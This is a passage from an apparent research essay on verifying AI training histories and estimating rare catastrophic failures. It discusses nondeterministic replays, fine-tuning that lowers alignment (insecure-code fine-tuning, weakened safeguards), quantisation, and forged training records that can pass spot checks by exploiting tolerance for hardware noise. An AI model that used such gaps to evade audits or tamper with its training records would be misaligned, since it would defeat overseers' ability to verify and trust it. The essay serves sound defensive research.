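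Feng and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the probability of rare failures to vary widely between training runs. Training does little to constrain behaviour that never appears in the training examples, and the behaviour that training left unconstrained varied most in their experiments. But their models had already learned to admit failure before reinforcement learning began, and the runs differed in how much of that habit they kept. A catastrophic behaviour would first have to arise, and nobody has measured how often that happens in some runs but not in others.

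### When a replay produces a different model

An estimator that uses the deployed model's own history avoids the problem of averages, but the code, data and seed may not be enough to reproduce that history. Chang and colleagues repeated one of their pretraining runs twice with the same seed, code and data but different hardware and software, then gave the new models the same safety training as the original. If the reruns had reproduced the original, the models should have agreed almost as closely as two models from one pretraining run, with a correlation near 0.985. The correlation was 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. The two reruns did not reproduce each other either, although both used the same kind of machine.

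The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on how the hardware divides up the work. Over a long run, these small differences can grow. Feng and colleagues deliberately produced large differences by keeping the seed and the order of the data fixed and changing only how the computer divided each batch into smaller groups, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six settings, the rate of admitting failure ranged from 19% to 85%. When they repeated a run with an identical setting, all five repetitions matched the original bit for bit.

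A developer who wants to replay a run later should therefore keep the hardware and software settings as well as the seed. A log of rounding decisions can replace the original hardware if it is no longer available. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the original developer calculates each step in higher precision than necessary, rounds the result, and records the direction of rounding wherever another machine might round the other way. Someone replaying the run then follows the recorded choices.

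The method gave identical weights on three types of graphics processor, both in training an image classifier with 23 million weights and in fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the replay took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Even in the most demanding setting, the replay needed only 20 to 25 corrections per update, but the log was still large, at about 20 megabytes per update for the language model, because the developer can't predict which few decisions will matter. The researchers had not yet adapted the method to training spread over many machines, which is how companies train large models.

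### Changes after the record ends

An accurate record of training can still stop too early. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a training run at its halfway point, then continued it ten times, changing only the later random choices. In the most variable of eight such tests, the share of failures that a model admitted ranged from 11% to 88% across the ten models, even though a record of the first half would have been identical for all of them.

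Short additional training can also introduce behaviour that was absent before. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on 5,400 examples of insecure code over 43 updates. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, showed no significant change in its general behaviour after eight updates, but by the end it scored three to four points lower on a ten-point alignment scale than a copy fine-tuned on secure code. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and finds that even general-purpose training data can weaken a model's safeguards, by an amount that depends on the seed.

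Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to make the model faster, also changes the model after training. If it changes the catastrophe detector's verdict on at most a fraction δ of inputs, the failure probability changes by at most δ. A developer could estimate δ by running both versions on the same inputs. A billion comparisons without a changed verdict would give a 95% upper bound on δ of three in a billion. But if none of the outputs were catastrophic, testing the quantised model alone on those inputs would give the same bound on its failure probability. Comparing the two versions by sampling can't show that an estimate of 10⁻¹² for the original also applies to the quantised model.

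Defining T so that it ends with the weights people actually use would, in principle, solve both problems. Rounding every weight once takes almost no compute compared with training, so E can easily follow this step. For later fine-tuning, E would continue from its saved explanation and process only the new updates. Whoever does the fine-tuning would have to keep and share a record of it, which may be difficult when a customer fine-tunes a model on private data. Someone must also check that the estimator G works with the quantised model's arithmetic, since M includes how the network performs its calculations.

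### False records

The developer, or someone who tampered with the model, might also supply a false record. A failure probability, unlike unlearning, doesn't depend on the training history. But a false record can still lead E to produce a wrong explanation, which G accepts without checking.

An outside inspector could check the deployed weights by replaying the whole training run and comparing the result. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* points out that a government that did this for every model would need as much compute as all AI developers combined. Most proposals therefore repeat only part of the training.

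*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the basic method, in which the inspector repeats only some of the steps between recorded checkpoints. Repeating more steps gives more confidence but takes more compute. Later researchers showed that false records can pass such checks by taking advantage of the tolerance allowed for hardware noise.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* adds a test that needs no retraining. A language model predicts examples especially well just after training on them, and the advantage gradually fades. An inspector can take a small sample of the data the developer claims to have used between two checkpoints and check whether the model's predictions improved on it at the right time. Invented checkpoints tend not to show this pattern. The paper reports that its checks can use as little as 1.3% of training compute, although an inspector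 sometimes has to retrain a few suspicious segments as well. No proof shows that the method catches every false record, and its authors expect it to miss changes to only a few training examples.

That weakness matters for rare failures, because a small part of training may be enough to cause one. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and an inspector repeats ten chosen at random. If the reported history is false for 30% of the segments, the inspector has a 97% chance of repeating at least one false one. If it is false for only one segment, the chance is 1%.

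Srivastava and colleagues avoid this problem by having an auditor repeat all the training. The developer and the auditor each store short fingerprints of the weights at regular intervals. If their final fingerprints differ, they compare earlier ones, halving the range each time, until they find where the two runs first diverged. With a fingerprint for each of ten million updates, this takes about 24 comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only the disputed update.

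ARC's explaining algorithm also has enough compute for a full replay. If the replay is exact, comparing its final weights with the deployed ones takes almost no extra compute, and a single concealed step would cause a mismatch. A match would not rule out that the developer prepared the starting weights in an earlier, unrecorded run, since every recorded step could still be genuine. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* addresses this by requiring the developer to commit, before training, to a random seed that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data.
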